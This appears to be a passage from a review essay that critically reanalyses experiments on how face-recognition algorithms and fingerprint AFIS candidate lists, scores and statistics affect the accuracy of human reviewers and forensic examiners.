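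The real algorithm was again right about every pair. The researchers reversed six of its answers, two for each viewing time, so that the aid was right 92.3% of the time, and told participants so. The initial accuracy for each viewing time below is calculated from the published averages.

| Viewing time | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 |
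| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 |
| All | 65.3% | 78.9% | 13.6 |

Participants' final accuracy was 78.9%, almost exactly what they would have achieved by tossing a coin to choose between their own initial answer and the aid's (78.8%). Even when they said "definitely", their initial answer was right only 73.9% of the time, or odds of less than 3 to 1. The odds that the aid was right were 12 to 1, so on average participants would have done better to follow it at every level of certainty.

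Judging by the counts of changed answers, participants whose first answer was wrong switched only about half the time when the aid was right, while those whose first answer was right gave it up about 40% of the time when the aid was wrong. They were therefore poor at telling the aid's right answers from its wrong ones.

What those decisions did depend on was certainty. Participants who had guessed switched to the aid's answer on 30% of the pairs where it was right and 33% of the pairs where it was wrong. For participants who had said "definitely", the figure was 6.7% in both cases. (These percentages include pairs on which the participant already agreed with the aid and had nothing to change.)

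Following the aid only when unsure corrects many mistakes, but it still allows two kinds of error. In Carragher and Hancock's data, the pairs that were difficult for people tended to be difficult for the real algorithm too. The accuracy of people working alone correlated with the algorithm's similarity scores at 0.56 for mated pairs and −0.27 for non-mated pairs. A person is therefore likely to feel unsure about the pairs the aid gets wrong, and so to follow it. On the much larger number of pairs the aid gets right, the same person sometimes feels sure of a wrong answer and overrules the aid.

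The correlation is far from perfect, especially for non-mated pairs, so people could in principle correct some errors. But they would need to know when their own impression is better than the aid's, and their certainty is a weak guide to that.

### Whether time pressure increases reliance

The aid helped significantly more at 2 seconds than at 10, and participants changed their answers more often, on 17.7% of pairs compared with 14.8%. The claim in the paper's title is based on these results. However, as Hua and colleagues acknowledge, people who had only 2 seconds made more mistakes at first and so disagreed with the aid more often. By a rough estimate from the reported numbers, participants switched to the aid's answer in about half of disagreements at 2 seconds and a little under half at 10. Most of the increase in changed answers therefore came from more frequent disagreement, and the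 evidence that hurried people give the aid more weight is weak.

Hua and colleagues also did not show that hurried people accept more of the aid's errors. Accuracy on pairs the aid answered wrongly fell by 44% of its initial level when participants had 2 seconds to view each pair, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. These differences were not statistically significant, but each participant saw only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

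Hua and colleagues had also run an earlier experiment with an easier face test. The results followed the predicted pattern, but the effects were not significant, despite a large sample. The researchers suggest that participants did so well alone that the aid could help them little, so they chose harder faces for the second experiment. This explanation is plausible, but only one of the two experiments found a significant effect, and that effect was small.

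### Trust and the people who beat the aid

If people lose accuracy mainly by overruling the aid's correct answers, those who trust it more should benefit more. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested this with 160 people in the US, who judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with an aid that was right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the aid. That was still below the aid's own accuracy, but this time people did better than the 88.6% expected from a coin toss between their own answers and the aid's.

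Before the aided half, 130 participants said they trusted the aid to help them and 30 said they did not. The median improvement was 10 percentage points among those who trusted it and 6.25 points among the rest. On the two pairs where the aid was wrong, participants who trusted it did worse, getting an average of 1.06 right compared with 1.33 for those who did not. Without help, both groups had got about 1.55 such pairs right.

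The difference in improvement amounts to about one and a half pairs in 40, and the difference on the aid's errors to about a quarter of a pair. Trusting the aid therefore helped overall in this test, where every error counted equally. It might not help an organisation that employs reviewers specifically to catch the algorithm's errors. Trust was also not randomly assigned, so people who trusted the aid may have differed in other ways.

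Overconfidence does not seem to explain why people overrule the aid. After the first half, participants estimated that they had been right 64% of the time, when the true figure was 82%, and they put the aid's accuracy at 88%. By their own estimates, they should have followed it almost always. Yet they expected to be right only 81.5% of the time with its help, and 79% of them predicted that they would fall short of the 95% accuracy they had read about. Carragher and colleagues suggest that people may neglect a stated probability when they judge a particular case. A participant may believe that the aid is usually right and still overrule it when two noses look obviously different.

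Some participants did much better than the average. With the aid's help, 37 matched its 95% accuracy, 22 scored 97.5%, and 15 made no mistakes. Only eight of the 37 had followed every answer it gave. Another eight had corrected both of its errors but overruled two of its correct answers. Without the aid, the 74 who matched or beat it had also been more accurate than the others, at 85.7% compared with 79.2%. Carragher and colleagues suggest that employers might look for skilled people who also trust automation.

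But a count of people who beat the aid does not show that they used it well, because some may have been lucky. One pair is worth 2.5 percentage points in a 40-pair test. An experiment by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested the same people with and without an algorithm's help. The 94 participants, recruited at German universities, judged four blocks of 48 pairs. They had no help in one block. In the others they saw answers from Facenet, a freely available algorithm from 2015, and were told that its accuracy was 95%, 70% or unknown. Its true accuracy was always about 93%.

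In the block without help, 30 participants scored higher than the algorithm. With help, 30 did so when the stated accuracy was 95%, 31 when it was 70%, and 40 when it was unknown. Seeing the algorithm's answers therefore hardly changed the number when the stated accuracy was 95% or 70%. The participants who scored higher may have been good at the task or lucky, and had not necessarily combined their judgement with the algorithm's.

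The stated accuracy also made little difference to average performance. People did significantly better with help than without it when the figure was 95% or unknown, and narrowly missed significance when it was 70%, but the three aided conditions did not differ significantly from one another. Carragher and Hancock also found no significant effect of telling people the aid's true accuracy. There is therefore little evidence that showing reviewers an algorithm's accuracy improves their decisions.

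### Rare non-mated pairs and similarity scores

Mueller and colleagues made only 16 of 160 pairs non-mated to imitate the rarity of impostors at a border, and told participants about the proportion. The participants lived in London, and the male faces reflected the city's ethnic mix. The algorithm, a research system from Imperial College London, was right about every pair without any changes by the researchers. Participants knew it had been more than 99.9% accurate on similar tests.

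Each participant rated every pair first alone and then with the algorithm's help. In one experiment, 54 people saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with the threshold at 0.5. In another, 56 people saw only "match" or "mismatch". Sensitivity improved by about the same amount in both. Nobody reached 100% accuracy, although anyone could have by always following the algorithm.

The two groups did differ in criterion. People who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned further towards "same" and so missed more non-mated pairs. Their criterion fell quickly during the session, even for ratings they made before seeing the algorithm's answer, apparently because they had learned from a long run of matches to expect another. Expecting a match reduces total errors when nine pairs in ten are mated, but it also makes people miss more of the non-mated pairs that border checks are meant to catch.

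Mueller and colleagues recommend showing scores for this reason. People who saw a score changed their ratings less when it was close to the algorithm's threshold, while those who saw only the algorithm's answer changed theirs by about the same amount whatever the underlying score. In a third experiment, which also supports the recommendation, 111 people judged the pairs without an algorithm. Their criterion did not differ significantly from that of the people who saw bare answers, but the people who saw scores leaned significantly less towards "same" than those without an algorithm. So scores may have reduced a bias that people develop even without an algorithm when non-mated pairs are rare.

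Mueller and colleagues ran the score and answer conditions as consecutive experiments, so they did not randomly assign people to one or the other. The algorithm also made no errors, so the experiments could not test whether scores help people catch an algorithm's errors.

In Carragher and Hancock's second experiment, participants who saw the aid's scores did not do significantly better than those who didn't, even though the scores should have helped them spot its errors. An algorithm's errors tend to have scores close to its threshold, and the aid's two wrong answers had scores of 0.45 and 0.55, closer to the threshold of 0.5 than those of any other pair. Participants could have caught both errors without overruling many correct answers by doubting the aid only when its score was very close to 0.5.

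Kokje and colleagues showed 75 people 160 pairs of faces with the answers Facenet had given, including its real errors. For half the pairs, they also showed a similarity percentage. The percentage raised people's accuracy by 1.1 percentage points and made them more certain. The gain came entirely from pairs the algorithm got right. On pairs it got wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage, but the difference was not statistically significant.

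Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score shown with an answer reassures people, while a score alone makes them weigh the evidence. This would reconcile their result with Mueller and colleagues' result, since Mueller's participants saw only scores. The explanation remains a guess because none of the three studies compared a score alone with a score added to an answer.

Kokje and colleagues also set the proportion of non-mated pairs at 50%, 10% or 5%. People leaned towards "same" when non-mated pairs were rare, but the proportion had no significant effect on their accuracy. This is weak evidence that rarity does not reduce accuracy, because each block of 40 pairs had only four non-mated pairs at 10% and two at 5%, and the algorithm was wrong on one of them in each case.

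### Advice on request or after a first judgement

People who judge the faces before seeing any advice might be better able to reject a wrong answer. In a second paper, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of delaying the advice. They again used Facenet, with male faces from a Glasgow database and an Arab database, and recruited participants online in Germany. The algorithm judged 92.5% of the pairs correctly, and the wrong answers were errors it had actually made.

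In the first experiment, 80 people saw the algorithm's answer beside the faces on half the pairs and could ask for it on the other half, which they did 26.5% of the time. When they asked, they usually followed the answer, whether it was right or wrong. Not asking kept them from being misled, but they also missed corrections to their own mistakes. Overall, they were about as accurate when they could choose to see the answer as when it was always shown.

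In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the algorithm's answer but sometimes had to ask for the similarity score. They asked on 12% of the pairs where the algorithm was right and 20% of those where it was wrong, which suggests they had some sense of which answers to doubt. But after asking, they followed the algorithm less, even when it was right, and were less accurate. People probably asked about the pairs they found hardest and would have made more mistakes on those anyway, so Kokje and colleagues' conclusion that the scores are detrimental does not follow.

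In the third experiment, 86 participants judged one block of 40 pairs without help and another with the algorithm's answer beside the faces. In a third block, they judged each pair first, saw the algorithm's answer only if it contradicted theirs, and could then change their answer. The table gives percentages of all the pairs in a block.

| Outcome | Answer beside the faces | Answer only after a disagreement |
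|---|---|---|
| Final judgement right | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Rejected a right answer | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Made the algorithm's mistake without seeing its answer | – | 1.9% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed advice can reduce overreliance while making people reject more correct answers. The totals in this experiment show the opposite. When the advice came later, people rejected fewer correct answers and let more of the algorithm's errors through, on 2.8% of pairs compared with 2.1%. More errors got through because the system showed no advice whenever a person and the algorithm made the same mistake.

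Kokje and colleagues note that the delayed arrangement does better on the algorithm's errors if those silent cases are excluded, but that comparison is unfair because it drops exactly the pairs that the person got wrong at first. A supervisor who adopts the arrangement can expect no warning when the person and the algorithm make the same mistake.

This 93.2% is the only average in the experiments with accurate aids that is higher than the algorithm's own accuracy. The margin over the algorithm's 92.5% is about one pair in 150, and the result did not differ significantly from the result with the answer shown beside the faces. It is too early to say that the design closed the gap.

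The participants' skill is a more likely explanation than the timing. Their first answers were right about 88% of the time, much closer to the algorithm's accuracy than in the experiments by Carragher and Hancock or Hua and colleagues. They also used the advice well, giving up 59% of their wrong answers when the algorithm was right but only 16% of their right answers when it was wrong. With ideal use of the advice, they would have been right about 95.5% of the time, if the pairs the algorithm got wrong had been no harder for them than the others.

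The algorithm's accuracy was also unusually easy for people to equal, since Facenet dates from 2015 and made 15 errors in every 200 pairs of neutral, front-facing portraits. If an algorithm made one error in 500, people who are right 88% of the time could add almost nothing to its accuracy, even if they used its answers ideally, and they could still make the results less accurate by overruling it.

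## Experiments with working fingerprint examiners

The volunteers in the face experiments saw an algorithm's answer for each pair, but an AFIS usually gives a fingerprint examiner only a list of candidates, whose order and scores can act as advice. Few researchers have tested how the ranking and scores affect working examiners, and most of the evidence comes from one project.

Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, sent specially prepared AFIS lists to 23 latent print examiners as part of their normal work. All 23 were qualified to testify in court, and 11 were certified by the International Association for Identification, their professional body. They worked remotely, through software they used for real cases, and did not know they were in a study. This is the project's great strength, because people who know a case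 is invented may not take its details seriously.

### Moving the matching print up and down the list

The first experiment used 160 latent prints of medium or low quality. Dror and Wertheim searched a database of just over 3,000 people's fingerprints with a NIST algorithm and kept 10 candidates for half of the latents and 20 for the other half. They then inserted the true match into about half of the examiners' lists, placing it first, near the top (second or third), near the bottom (eighth or fifteenth) or last. Different examiners received the same latent with its match in different places, so the matches in first place were no easier on average than those lower down.

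The examiners had to compare every candidate with the latent and choose identification, exclusion or inconclusive, even after finding a match. Each examiner made 2,400 comparisons, for a total of 55,200. The candidate was the true match in 1,832 of these, and the examiners missed 502 of those matches (27.4%). The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Place of the match | Comparisons | Inconclusive | Excluded | Missed in total |
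|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 920 | 12.1% | 14.1% | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 304 | 12.2% | 16.1% | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 304 | 15.5% | 15.8% | 31.3% |
| Last | 304 | 11.2% | 15.1% | 26.3% |

The match's position had no significant main effect on misses (p = 0.336), and examiners did as well with the match in last place as in first. A small effect remains possible. If we treat the comparisons as independent, the data are compatible with anything from about 2 percentage points fewer misses to about 6 points more when the match was below first place.

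Dror and Wertheim count an inconclusive answer as an error because they assume the examiner could and should have made an identification. That assumption is questionable for poor latents, so some of the 229 inconclusive answers among the 502 misses may have been the right response.

Examiners spent significantly longer on the match when it was first in the list than when the same match was anywhere else. The true difference between first and last place was probably larger than the measured one, because the time for the last candidate included pressing extra buttons to submit the list.

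Examiners also missed more matches when they decided quickly, and this relationship was stronger when the match was below first place. The published equation predicts the chance of a miss from the match's position on the list and the logarithm of the comparison time. When the logarithm is 3, or about 20 seconds if the times are in seconds, the predicted miss rate is 55% for a match lower on the list and 42% for one in first place. When it is 6, or nearly 7 minutes, the rates are 17% and 22%. The effect of position therefore reverses in the equation, at a little over 2 minutes, which is why it disappears in the overall miss rates, although Dror and Wertheim describe it as diminishing when examiners take longer.

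Dror and Wertheim conclude that examiners spent less time on candidates lower down and, as a result, missed more identifications. But the examiners chose how long to spend on each comparison, and the report cautions earlier that the link between time and errors is only a correlation. Examiners may have given every first candidate a fairly full look but given up quickly on difficult ones further down. The quick comparisons lower on the list would then include more difficult pairs than the quick comparisons in first place, and so more misses, even if position never changed anyone's conclusion. Only the result for all comparisons together is firm, and it shows no significant effect.

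The examiners may have been right to look longer at the first candidate. It was the true match in a quarter of all the lists, while each of the other three positions held the match in about one list in 12. In real searches the first candidate can be even more likely to be the match, because the best current software almost always ranks the right finger first in NIST's tests on prints from FBI casework.

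### Why false identifications cluster at the top

The examiners made 49 false identifications, which clustered around the first and second places on the list. The odds of a false identification fell by about 35% with each step down a list of 10 and by about 42% with each step down a list of 20.

Some of these errors were probably clicking mistakes. In 37 of the 49 cases, the examiner had identified more than one print on the same list, although examiners knew that a list could contain only one match. Examiners suggested that people might have clicked a button two or three times, or habitually clicked the wrong one. Dror and Wertheim therefore repeated the analysis with the remaining 12 errors, about one for every 300 lists. They are rightly uneasy about removing the others, because an examiner who expects a match at the top of a list may also click carelessly there.

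With 12 errors, the link to position was still significant for the lists of 10 (p = 0.007) but no longer for the lists of 20 (p = 0.09). Dror and Wertheim therefore slightly overstate the agreement when they write that both analyses gave the same results.

In the first experiment, Dror and Wertheim moved only the matching print, although summaries of the study sometimes describe the lists as shuffled. The non-matching prints stayed in the algorithm's order, so those near the top were also the most similar to the latent. Examiners may have wrongly identified them because of that similarity, and might have done so wherever the prints appeared in the list.

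Dror and Wertheim reply that false identifications also occurred on lists that included the true match. They argue that if similarity caused these errors, the errors would occur only on lists without the true match, because the true match is the most similar print.

The reply doesn't settle the matter, because an examiner who decides on each candidate in turn can be misled by a close look-alike before getting to the true match. With a smudged or partial latent, a look-alike can seem closer than the true match, and AFIS algorithms sometimes rank one higher for the same reason. So if similarity causes false identifications, some should also occur on lists that include the true match, and they should be near the top.

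The individual errors are weak evidence too. Examiners made four false identifications on the lists of 20 that included the match, and Dror and Wertheim stress that the match was further down the list each time. But all four are among the errors they remove as possibly clerical, which means that the examiner had identified more than one print on each of those lists. The other identification may well have been the true match, so these are not clear cases of an examiner choosing the top candidate instead of the right one.

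An experimenter has to show the same non-matching print at different positions in the list to separate the effect of position from the effect of similarity. The two later experiments did this for some of the lists.

The error rate itself should not be applied to real searches. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, point out that prints selected by an AFIS search are more similar to the latent, and a search of millions of people will find closer look-alikes than a search of 3,000. Dror and Wertheim also warn against reading their figures as an error rate for casework.

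### Scores and shuffled lists

The second and third experiments used new prints and the same general design. In some lists, Dror and Wertheim spread the scores further apart, so that high scores became higher and low ones lower. In some they also shuffled the images, so that a random print stood beside each score. (Their description of the second experiment's method mentions only the change to the scores, but the results include the shuffled lists.)

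| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varied | Place of the match | Scores, order | Place of the match, scores, order |
| Matches missed | 502 of 1,832 (27.4%) | 304 of 1,224 (24.8%) | 285 of 1,832 (15.6%) |
| Effect of place or order on misses | None significant | More misses in shuffled lists (p = 0.004) | None significant |
| Effect of spreading the scores on misses | Not tested | None significant | No main effect |
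| False identifications | 49 | 31 | 22 |

Dror and Wertheim state in their abstract that the scores of the matching prints did not affect the examiners. They found no main effect of spreading the scores, but other results in the same report conflict with the abstract's claim.

In the second experiment, shuffling a list raised the odds of missing the match by about 47%. If shuffled and unshuffled lists were equally common, the miss rate rose from roughly 21% to 28%. This is the project's clearest sign that how a list is presented can change an examiner's conclusion about a true match. But shuffling changed both the match's position and its score. A match that had been high on the list with a high score usually moved down and got a lower score, and the average score for the match fell from 2,936 to 1,539. Dror and Wertheim suggest that examiners were deferring to the score.

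A further analysis partly supports them, since examiners missed fewer matches when the score was higher (p = 0.008). In the unshuffled lists, however, a higher score also means that the algorithm found the two prints more alike, and examiners probably found those comparisons easier too. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that scores or rank influence misses, but it doesn't provide a good way to tell which.

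False identifications again clustered at the top of the list in the second experiment. In the lists of 10, the published regression implies that about 12 of the 16 errors occurred on shuffled lists and about 11 of the 16 in first place. At least seven or so must then have been in first place on a shuffled list, where the print was no more similar to the latent than any other. This rough calculation favours an effect of position over an effect of similarity alone. However, Dror and Wertheim do not give the positions separately for shuffled lists, and they did not remove possible clerical errors this time.

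The effect of a print's position on a list may not come from the algorithm's ranking. Examiners who work down a list and know that it can hold only one match have a reason not to identify a second print after the first. Mistaken identifications would then be more common near the top of any list, including one a colleague compiled by hand.

The third experiment varied all the factors together and mostly did not replicate the earlier findings. Neither the position of the match (p = 0.884) nor shuffling (p = 0.568) had a significant main effect on misses. Position also had no significant effect on viewing time (p = 0.299), although that effect had been the most robust result of the first experiment. Examiners looked longer at a match when its score was higher, and Dror and Wertheim describe the scores as "very important" for viewing time.

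The researchers also searched for the combination of factors that best predicted misses, starting with a large model and removing factors that did not help. The result was not what they expected. Misses seemed to increase with time and to be less likely when the match was below first place, but several interactions had effects in the opposite direction. The published coefficients are rounded too heavily to work out the net effect, since the scores are in the thousands and even an error in the fourth decimal place matters. A model chosen from so many possibilities is weak evidence until someone replicates the result with new data.

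Examiners probably respond to the way an AFIS presents its candidates. The evidence that this changes their conclusions is much weaker than the study's reputation might suggest, and it does not support the claim that rank matters but scores don't. The 2012 journal version covers only the first experiment, so its readers do not learn that the viewing-time result failed to replicate.

Laboratories could easily show the candidates in random order, but Dror and Wertheim decline to recommend this until someone has tested whether the ranking also helps examiners reach the right answer.

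### Quality maps and likelihood ratios

Other software is meant to help examiners compare prints by showing which parts of a latent print are clear or measuring how strongly two prints correspond.

Langenburg, Champod and Genessay (2012) tested three kinds of help for examiners in *Informing the judgments of fingerprint analysts*. The first was a quality tool that assessed the clarity of the ridge detail. The second was a statistical tool that gave a likelihood ratio for the features the two prints shared. This ratio is the probability of the observed features if the prints come from the same finger, divided by their probability if they come from different fingers. The third was information about which features a group of trained experts had agreed on, so it came from people rather than an algorithm.

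The experts' consensus helped most. Participants who saw it chose minutiae more consistently and accurately, and their reported decisions were also more accurate for both same-source and different-source prints. The quality tool changed which minutiae participants chose but had limited influence on their decisions. The likelihood ratios did not appear to influence decisions.

These results differ from those of the face experiments, in which random labels from a computer moved volunteers' answers about as much as labels from a person. But the advice was also different. A label such as "same" gives a conclusion, whereas a likelihood ratio leaves the examiner to decide how large a number is large enough, and the examiner's training gives no rule for this. The consensus markings show places on the print that the examiner can check. Advice about where to look is plausibly more useful to an expert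 than a number that summarises what they have already seen, but the study did not directly test this.

The finding could also mean either that examiners resist being misled by a statistic or that they ignore one that would have corrected them. The lack of influence is good only if the tool has little to add to their own judgment.

### FRStat

The best-known later program is FRStat, which the US Army's criminal investigation laboratory began using in casework in March 2017. *FRStat* (Koertner, 2025), a presentation by one of the laboratory's examiners, explains how the program works and how colleagues received it.

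The examiner first marks the minutiae that correspond on the two prints. For each pair of marks, the software measures the distance between them, d = √(x² + y²), and the difference in angle, Δθ. It combines the measurements from all the pairs into one similarity statistic, then compares it with results from about 2,000 mated and 2,000 non-mated pairs of prints with the same number of marked features (5 to 15). Because two examiners will not place their marks in exactly the same spots, the software repeats the calculation with small random variations and uses the lower end of a 99% confidence interval as a cautious value.

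The laboratory's early reports gave the result as a ratio. In one example, the observed correspondence was about 96,000 times more probable for impressions from the same source than for impressions from different sources. A ratio of 10 or more counted as a positive association.

Critics objected that this looked like a likelihood ratio, which the laboratory did not claim it was. According to the software's record, *FRStat Software* (2021), the program calculates the probability of the observed statistic "or more extreme" in each set of pairs. If s is the observed value, its ratio is

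P(S ≤ s | same source) / P(S ≥ s | different sources)

whereas a likelihood ratio compares the heights of the two distributions at s itself. The two can differ a good deal. Take two bell curves of equal width, with centres four standard deviations apart, and a score at the centre of the same-source curve. The first ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.0000317, or about 15,800. The likelihood ratio is about 2,980. A juror who took the larger number for a likelihood ratio would overestimate the evidence by a factor of five.

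After consulting statisticians, the laboratory devised wording that gives the two probabilities separately. In Koertner's example, the correspondence is greater than in 89% of impressions from the same source, and 0.71% of impressions from different sources show greater correspondence.

FRStat has little opportunity to change an examiner's mind at the Army laboratory, because examiners use it only after they have completed the usual assessment and concluded that the prints are associated. Koertner calls the result "icing on the cake". A low result could in principle lead an examiner to reconsider, but Koertner gives no count of how often this happened. This order keeps the software from influencing the examiner's initial judgement, but that judgement still affects the statistic, which depends on the features the examiner has marked as corresponding. Any doubtful minutiae among them go into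 the calculation too. The result is therefore a useful check on how unusual the claimed correspondence would be, but not an independent second opinion.

The examiners' first reactions suggest that many would have been inclined to overrule the software. Some could not understand how 15 corresponding points could produce a ratio of only 10, and some feared that managers would value the score over their opinion. Koertner reports that most of the laboratory's examiners came to defend the software after training and encouragement. The laboratory sent it to more than 80 other forensic providers, and people downloaded the later open-source version more than 1,000 times, but Koertner knows of no other laboratory that has used it in casework. Examiners at other laboratories worried that the scores might understate the strength of the evidence, that the result varied slightly from one run to the next,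 and that they would have to testify about statistics.

Swofford's thesis, *Development and Implementation of Computational Algorithms in Forensic Fingermark Examination* (2022), covers the validation of FRStat and of DFIQI, a tool for measuring print quality. It also examines the views of examiners, laboratory managers, lawyers and judges, and describes the introduction of FRStat at a federal laboratory. This work helps show whether the software can distinguish mated from non-mated pairs and whether people want to use it. There still seems to be no controlled experiment in which examiners judge the same pairs with and without an FRStat result. The nearest substitute is Langenburg and colleagues' finding for an earlier statistical tool.

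### How a comparison print changes the judgement that a latent is usable

In principle, examiners decide whether a latent is worth comparing by looking at the latent alone. If a candidate on the screen can change that decision, an AFIS may influence an examiner's work before the final conclusion.

*Cognitive and contextual influences in determination of latent fingerprint suitability* (Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim, 2013) tested this with 24 examiners, 13 of them certified. The examiners again believed they were doing casework. The latents came from 16 donors, and four other certified examiners had graded each latent from highly suitable to highly unsuitable. The 24 examiners saw some latents alone, some beside a matching print and some beside a non-matching one. No examiner saw the same latent twice.

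When examiners saw a latent alone, they judged whether it was suitable for identification, unsuitable or questionable. When they saw a pair, they gave an ordinary conclusion. The researchers took an identification or exclusion to mean that the examiner found the latent suitable, and an inconclusive answer to mean that the examiner found it questionable. The table gives the results for borderline latents, about which the four graders had disagreed or been unsure.

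| Inferred judgement | Latent alone | With a matching print | With a non-matching print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 32.5% | 21.0% | 57.3% |
| Questionable | 19.8% | 41.9% | 10.4% |
| Unsuitable | 47.7% | 37.1% | 32.3% |

The differences are large, but part of them probably comes from how the researchers inferred suitability. Excluding a finger takes much less detail than identifying one. If a latent shows a loop but hardly any minutiae, an examiner can't use it to identify a finger but can safely exclude a finger with a whorl. The latent then counts as suitable when compared with that non-matching print, but as questionable when compared with its match, because the examiner can at best reach an inconclusive answer. An examiner whose opinion of the latent never changed could therefore produce the pattern in the table.

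Even the figures for "unsuitable", the one answer that examiners gave directly in both tasks, are not quite comparable, because it meant unsuitable for identification when examiners saw a latent alone and unsuitable for any firm conclusion when they saw a pair. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues recognise that suitability may depend on the print beside the latent, and leave open whether the additional exclusions were right.

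When examiners saw a highly unsuitable latent print beside its match, they treated it as suitable in 18 of 335 cases. Only one of these was a correct identification, and the other 17 were false exclusions. Beside a non-matching print, they treated such a latent as suitable in 43 of 334 cases. If all 43 were exclusions, examiners excluded the non-matching finger about 2.5 times as often as the matching one. An exclusion from such a poor print is therefore only weak evidence of a non-match, and some examiners were apparently reading smudges as real differences. The comparison prints did not come from an AFIS search, and candidates chosen for their similarity would presumably have been harder to exclude.

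A comparison print can also change what examiners see in a usable latent. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which examiners marked fewer minutiae on a latent when its match was beside it. The earlier researchers suggested that the match had narrowed the examiners' search or changed their standard for what counts as a feature. If so, an examiner who looks at the top candidate too early may record fewer of the latent's features than one who studies the latent alone.

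In a second experiment, the examiners judged latents without a comparison print. A line of text above each latent gave a previous examiner's supposed verdict. The examiners called 49% of the latents unsuitable when the text read "unsuitable" and 45% when it read "suitable", a significant difference. The text had no significant effect on how often they called a latent suitable. Certification made no significant difference in this experiment, but in the first, certified examiners had been less affected by a matching print. Fraser-Mackenzie and colleagues therefore suggested training as a remedy. However, examiners who choose to seek certification may differ from the others in motivation or skill.

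Finally, the researchers emailed each of the 24 examiners one matching pair from a supposed major case and told them that a colleague had already identified it. The latents were of borderline quality or worse. Only two examiners agreed with the identification, one excluded the finger, six found the pair inconclusive and 15 said that something in the images was unsuitable. It is impossible to know whether the colleague's identification influenced the two who agreed, because no group judged the same pairs without being told about the case and the identification.

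## Tests on the look-alikes that algorithms select

An algorithm can change a person's conclusion just by choosing which pairs the person compares. Larger databases contain closer look-alikes, and better algorithms are better at finding them. To measure how well people reject these look-alikes, researchers show participants non-mated pairs that algorithms have selected, but no answer, rank or score.

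### Why larger searches return closer look-alikes

Two people picked at random seldom look alike enough to be mistaken for each other. In a search, however, the top non-mated record is the one with the highest score among everyone in the database other than the person being searched for. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) reports that these top scores tend to be higher than the scores of ordinary non-mated pairs.

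Suppose a search compares a probe with N records of other people, and the comparisons are independent. At a threshold where the false match rate is 1/N, the expected number of false matches is N × 1/N = 1, so the closest look-alike usually scores near that threshold. It is about as similar to the probe as the closest of N random pairs are to each other, so a database of a million people usually produces a closer look-alike than a database of 1,000. The right person's record, if it is there, gets the same score in both.

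*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that non-mated scores rose as a database grew, while mated scores hardly changed. The paper adds that the number of people in the database from the same demographic group as the person in the probe matters most. For example, adding men to a database supplies few look-alikes for a woman.

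People find a high-scoring pair harder to tell apart only if they see the resemblance that the algorithm measures. Argueta and colleagues tested this with mock witnesses, who saw photographs of a "culprit" and then tried to pick him out of a line-up of six faces. In some line-ups, the researchers replaced him with the closest look-alike that the ArcFace algorithm found in a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 images. Witnesses were more likely to make a wrong identification, and more confident in it, when the gallery was larger.

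Part of this effect may come from the other five faces, which the researchers chose from further down the similarity ranking and kept the same whichever gallery supplied the look-alike. A closer look-alike therefore stood out more from the rest of the line-up. Witnesses also work from memory, so the experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect on a reviewer who has both photographs on the screen.

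### Candidate lists from a passport database

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the task Australian passport staff do when they check for identity fraud. A commercial algorithm from Cognitec compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar faces of other people. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They shuffled the faces and showed no scores, so the algorithm could influence people only through the faces it selected.

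The participants were 24 passport reviewers with limited training, seven specialist facial examiners, and 48 untrained students and members of the public. Each person judged 180 lists and had up to 18 seconds per list to choose a face or answer that the applicant was not there. The untrained participants were right on 47.6% of the lists, the reviewers on 48.1% and the examiners on 69.1%. Answering "not there" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists but would have caught no fraud.

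The examiners did better because they chose fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was in the list, they wrongly answered "not there" about as often as everyone else. Years in the job made no measurable difference within either professional group, and individual passport officers' scores ranged from 20% to 85% correct. With only seven examiners, the study can't show whether training, natural ability or self-selection explains their advantage. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven super-recognisers scored 76% on the same test, not significantly more than forensic examiners, so natural ability may explain much of the advantage.

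White and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the size of the database. In an earlier study by other researchers, people who looked for a face among ten photographs made errors on only 30% of the lists. Those photographs were taken minutes apart, while the adult passport photographs in White's study were nearly ten years apart on average. But ageing mainly makes it harder to recognise the right person, and White's participants also made many errors when the right person was absent. The comparison is indirect evidence because the two studies used different people and different photographs.

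White and colleagues also found that accuracy was higher for non-Caucasian applicants (52.3%) than for Caucasian ones (48.1%), although most studies find that people are worse at comparing faces from other racial groups. About three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the algorithm had many more potential look-alikes for a Caucasian applicant. The algorithm may also have been worse at finding convincing look-alikes for non-Caucasian applicants. White and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and they offer the explanation only as a possibility.

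White and colleagues also suggest estimating a whole system's accuracy by halving the algorithm's benchmark score, but this is too simple. The benchmark measures how often the right person appears on the list, so it should be multiplied by the share of listed matches that people find, not by their accuracy over lists with and without a match. Real lists also contain far fewer matches than the test lists did. If one application in 400 is fraudulent, a reviewer who checks 60 lists a day will see a fraudulent one about every seven working days. White and colleagues expect people to miss more matches when matches are that rare.

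### Longer lists and newer algorithms

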